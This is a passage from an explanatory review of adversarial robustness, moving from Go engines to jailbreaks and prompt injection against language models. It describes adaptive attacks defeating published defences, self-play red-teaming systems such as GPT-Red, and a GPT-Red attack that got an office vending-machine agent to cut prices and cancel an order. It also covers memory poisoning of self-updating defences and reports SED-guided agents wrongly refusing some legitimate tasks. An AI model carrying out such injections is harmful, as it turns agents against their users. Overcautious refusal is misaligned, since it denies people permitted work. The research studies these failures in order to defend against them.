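In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, and he credits the examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many unusual cases to cover and some large ring with the right combination of features will still cause a mistake. The interview may have taken place some time before publication, since the article is adapted from a podcast and the interviewer describes the original research as a year or two old.

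KataGo has since moved its main training run to transformer networks, according to August and September 2026 updates on its training site. The September update reports that training is going well but that problems with the process are probably keeping the new networks from reaching their full strength. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

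Fewer misreadings could mean fewer weaknesses for an adversary to exploit, and these transformers have a far more developed training programme than Tseng and colleagues' transformer had. But AI Sensei reports no results against trained adversaries, and strength in ordinary games did not protect earlier versions. The latest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Their win rates therefore cannot be applied to today's program. Measuring its robustness would require training new adversaries against it, using at least as much compute as the successful attacks, with KataGo searching at high visit counts.

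## Does repeated retraining protect language models from new attacks?

Researchers have focused on two kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its user or developer. The attacker can put these instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working, so they don't need to interact with the model directly.

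Developers have responded much as the Go researchers did, by retraining models on attacks, so most of the evidence concerns retrained policies. The main exception is a system that leaves the model unchanged and updates a memory of past attacks during use.

### Why fixed attacks make a poor test

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

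The defences' designers had mostly tested them on fixed collections of known attacks, or on general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that revise their attempts based on how the defended system responds. Some were language models trained by reinforcement learning and others were search programs. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

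The gap was large for every type of defence. Two defences that rearrange or mark the text a model receives had attack success rates as low as 1% on a fixed set of injections and above 95% against an adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among four filters that try to detect attacks, the most resistant still let 71% through. Against MELON, which depends on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

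A fixed test estimates how often a defence fails on attacks chosen in advance, but a real attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt should need fewer. Littman's soccer policies similarly did well against a random player but badly against challengers trained to beat them.

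Designers also tend to develop a defence using attacks like those in the test. Three of the twelve defences trained a model on attacks prepared in advance, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on such attacks did not make image classifiers robust either. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but it protected the classifier only against the kinds of attack used.

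Nasr and colleagues also found two limits to automated testing. On a selected set of tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The models that researchers use to judge whether an answer is harmful can also be fooled, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

A year later, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that browse the web for a user, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their attacker knew how each defence worked and could query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. On average, it got the agent to complete its final goal, such as downloading a file, about 92% of the time, whether the agent saw only screenshots or also received a list of the page's elements. The defences screened pages, checked actions or changed the agent's prompt,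 so the result does not show how well a retrained agent would do.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

If training on old attacks fails because attackers switch to new ones, developers can let the attacker keep learning during training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Self-RedTeam, named after "red-teaming", the practice of testing a system by attacking it.

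One language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make the defender respond wrongly. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model then determines whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The defender's main reward goes up or down by one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and by another depending on whether it refused when it should have. The attacker gets the opposite reward. The table shows the defender's total with illustrative values of 2 points for harm and 1 for refusal.

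| Request | Defender's answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Harmful | Responds without refusing or doing harm | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The harmless requests stop the defender from learning to refuse everything. The attacker also earns a separate reward for keeping each request's original intent, so it cannot win by turning every harmless request into a harmful one. Both roles earn a small reward for using the required format.

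Liu and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary training on fixed attacks. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary conversations to preserve their general usefulness. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates on existing collections of attacks, and the last shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

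| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Do Anything Now | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 95.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.3% |

Self-play clearly helped on the first collection, helped a little on the second, and did not help on the third. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of about 17% over fixed attacks across all their safety tests.

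Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The self-play defender learned to block whatever worked, so the attacker had to find other tactics.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished models against three existing automated attack methods that revise their prompts for each target. Against the 14B model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single message, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. Against the 7B model, X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time.

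These tests compared the self-play models only with the original ones. They therefore do not show that self-play achieves its purpose, which was to protect against an adaptive attacker better than training on fixed attacks does. Liu and colleagues also did not train a new attacker against the finished defender, which Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

### The theorem behind self-play

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. In the theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and refusing is always safe. The proof has three steps:

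1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1.
2. The attacker cannot improve on its equilibrium policy, so the defender must already be scoring −1 at equilibrium.
3. The defender could refuse everything instead and score at least 0. It would gain by changing its policy, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

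The first assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say that this is hard to achieve exactly and that the theorem does not guarantee it. Their tests suggest that training did not reach one. PAIR, which attacks with single messages like the attacker in the theorem, still succeeded some of the time against each of the three trained models they tested it on. This evidence is inconclusive because the judge in that test may have disagreed with the one used in training, and because a defender whose answers are partly random can give harmful ones even at an equilibrium, as explained below.

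The second assumption is that refusing scores zero, or at least better than doing harm. Otherwise the defender would have no safe option to fall back on. Whether this holds depends on how the reward weights harm and refusal. In the reward table above, every harmful answer scores below every refusal. If the two counted equally, a harmful answer to an apparently harmless request would score 0, the same as refusing it, and the proof would no longer rule out the harmful answer.

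The third assumption is that the judge recognises harm. The theorem guarantees only that answers will be safe according to the judge, so it doesn't cover attacks that fool both the judge and the defender. Liu and colleagues give good evidence that their gains didn't come only from fitting one judge. When they trained with a different judge and tested with the original one, the model improved on most measures. But agreement between two judges on known attacks doesn't show that either would resist an attack designed to fool it.

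The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. When answers vary, an equilibrium limits only their average score. Suppose that for one prompt the defender gives an excellent answer (+1) half the time and a harmful one (−1) the other half, for an average of 0. If the attacker can already hold the defender to 0 with another prompt, it gains nothing by switching to this one. The defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt the attacker never uses. The players can therefore be at an equilibrium even though half of the defender's answers to that prompt are harmful.

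The game consists of one message and one answer, so the theorem does not cover harm that builds up over a conversation. It gives a reason to train both sides together but does not show that any particular model is safe.

### Separate models for attack and defence

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a variation developed at Microsoft. It uses separate models for the attacker and defender and freezes one while the other learns, switching every ten training steps. The attacker first trains alone, because when both start from scratch, the defender soon dominates and has little left to learn from. Blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

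The table compares defenders that all started from Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is another method that trains separate attacker and defender models. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
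| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

A larger attacker produced a safer defender, which is consistent with the idea that a defender learns only from attacks strong enough to challenge it. AdvGame had the best safety results but refused many more harmless requests. Small differences in this table mean little, because Liu and colleagues reported much better results for Self-RedTeam with the same starting model, with an attack success rate of 22.2% on Do Anything Now and 96% of harmless requests answered.

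The Microsoft attacker became less varied as it trained against a live opponent, and settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They think the narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender remained weak against the Do Anything Now prompts, which differ from those the attacker produced.

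The finished defenders were tested only on existing collections of attacks. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, low attack success rates on such tests are weak evidence about what a new attacker could do.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried the same approach on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that the company built from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. They call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. Each round of training works as follows:

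1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data. It also picks one place where the attacker may insert content, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
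4. The defender carries on with its task after the system inserts the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once it found one that worked, it had little incentive to explore others. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders, including some very robust to different kinds of attack. No single method worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its particular weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others. AlphaStar's developers sought the same benefit from a league of opponents.

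In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared this kind of self-play with training against attackers that did not learn. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. So the attacker was not just cycling through old attacks, and it had not forgotten how to beat earlier opponents, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner had.

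In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more cases than the human competitors had. It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used attacks from less capable predecessors in training since GPT-5.2.

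### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it hadn't trained on, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each kind of task, and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but a large share of the attacks in the hardest tests probably succeeded.

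On one especially difficult class of direct injections, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but by then those attacks were a fixed set made for other models.

The most demanding test gave GPT-Red new competition scenarios and let it query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. The test left out the safeguards that surround the model in real products, so an outside attacker would probably do worse with the same methods.

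Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 17 attempts. Real attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so the true figure could be quite different.

GPT-Red adapted to the finished GPT-5.6 during this test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. In Go, attackers whose attacks the defender had trained on also did badly, but a newly trained attacker then won most of its games. The equivalent test here would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how much its success rate rises.

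Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training both the attacker and the defender. They hope each more robust model will help train a better attacker, whose attacks will then make the next model more robust. They also write that robustness "remains far from solved". This is consistent with their hope, because the defender could keep improving while new attackers still find ways to beat it, as they did after nine rounds in Go.

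Retraining may work better for language models than it did in Go, because OpenAI trained on a much wider range of attacks than the nine Go adversaries provided, and GPT-5.6 did generalise from weaker attacks to stronger ones. But the range of possible attacks on language models is also far wider than in Go. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the figures for GPT-5.6 may not apply to them.

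### Learning from attacks during use

In all of these studies, the defender stops learning before its final test. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SED, that learns while under attack. It changes only the instructions that the language model receives, not the model's parameters.

After each task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent did something harmful, the system stores the episode and writes a general rule from it. The rule describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. The system groups related rules under broader ones, which may catch variations that the specific rules don't cover. Before the next task, it selects up to three relevant rules, together with the broader rules above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.

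This is closer to opponent modelling than retraining is, because new evidence about attackers changes the agent's behaviour immediately. But the rules describe kinds of attack, without tracking an individual attacker or predicting its next move. They work like the library of known types described earlier and share its main weakness. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may do less well against attacks that differ greatly from past ones.

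They tested SED against two automated attackers, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, which query the defended agent and refine their prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo also collects successful strategies as it runs. The table gives attack success rates for three open models, with the best result from four other defences for comparison.

| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
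| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED did best in every case, but it led by a wide margin mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most vulnerable model. On Kimi K3 it beat the next-best defence by only two to three points. SED also cut the success rate of a fixed set of prompt injections on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49% to 0.42%.

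The system blocked more attacks when it turned past ones into general rules. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showing the agent similar past attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Writing rules cut it to 28%, and grouping the rules cut it to 18%.

### How much the continual updating added

SED defended a GLM-5.2 agent better when it kept learning than when it relied on the rules it had already learned. Le and colleagues froze SED's memory after the first 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming continued to attack the agent. Over the whole test, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning.

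Continued learning therefore helped, but most of the benefit came from the first 100 requests. The four-point difference comes from a single run and amounts to about 13 successful attacks if that run used the benchmark's 320 requests, as the percentages suggest. Still, this is the most direct comparison here between a defence that keeps updating and one that stops.

SED can learn only from attacks that succeed. In one test with 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10, mostly near the start, when the memory was nearly empty. This may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives one bad answer, but if an agent can transfer money or delete files, the first successful attack may do serious damage. A developer can reduce the problem by loading rules from earlier attacks before release.

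The judge also has to detect that an attack succeeded for the system to learn from it. Le and colleagues used the same underlying model as both agent and judge, so the judge may miss the same kinds of harm that the agent does.

Learning from mistakes made the agent somewhat too cautious. Le and colleagues took rules that SED had learned from harmful tasks and applied them to harmless ones. On a set of multi-step tasks, the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it wrongly refused 5.1% of tasks, up from none. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of those tasks included steps that looked harmful on their own. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. The losses were small, but the test was short, and such rules could accumulate over months of use.

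The two attackers adapted to SED as it changed, which makes this a better test of live updating than any of the Go experiments. But both were existing methods that Le and colleagues ran with a limited number of queries. Nasr and colleagues recommend designing attacks around a defense's particular weaknesses, and nobody did this for SED.

No one attacked the updating itself, either. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers planted false memories that influenced self-updating agents in later sessions, but they did not test SED against such attacks. SED is a plausible target because its judge and rule-writing system both read text written by attackers. An attacker who could influence the rules might weaken the defence or make it refuse legitimate users. Unlike Li and Huang's poker agent, SED has no limit on the harm a misleading opponent could do through a bad update.
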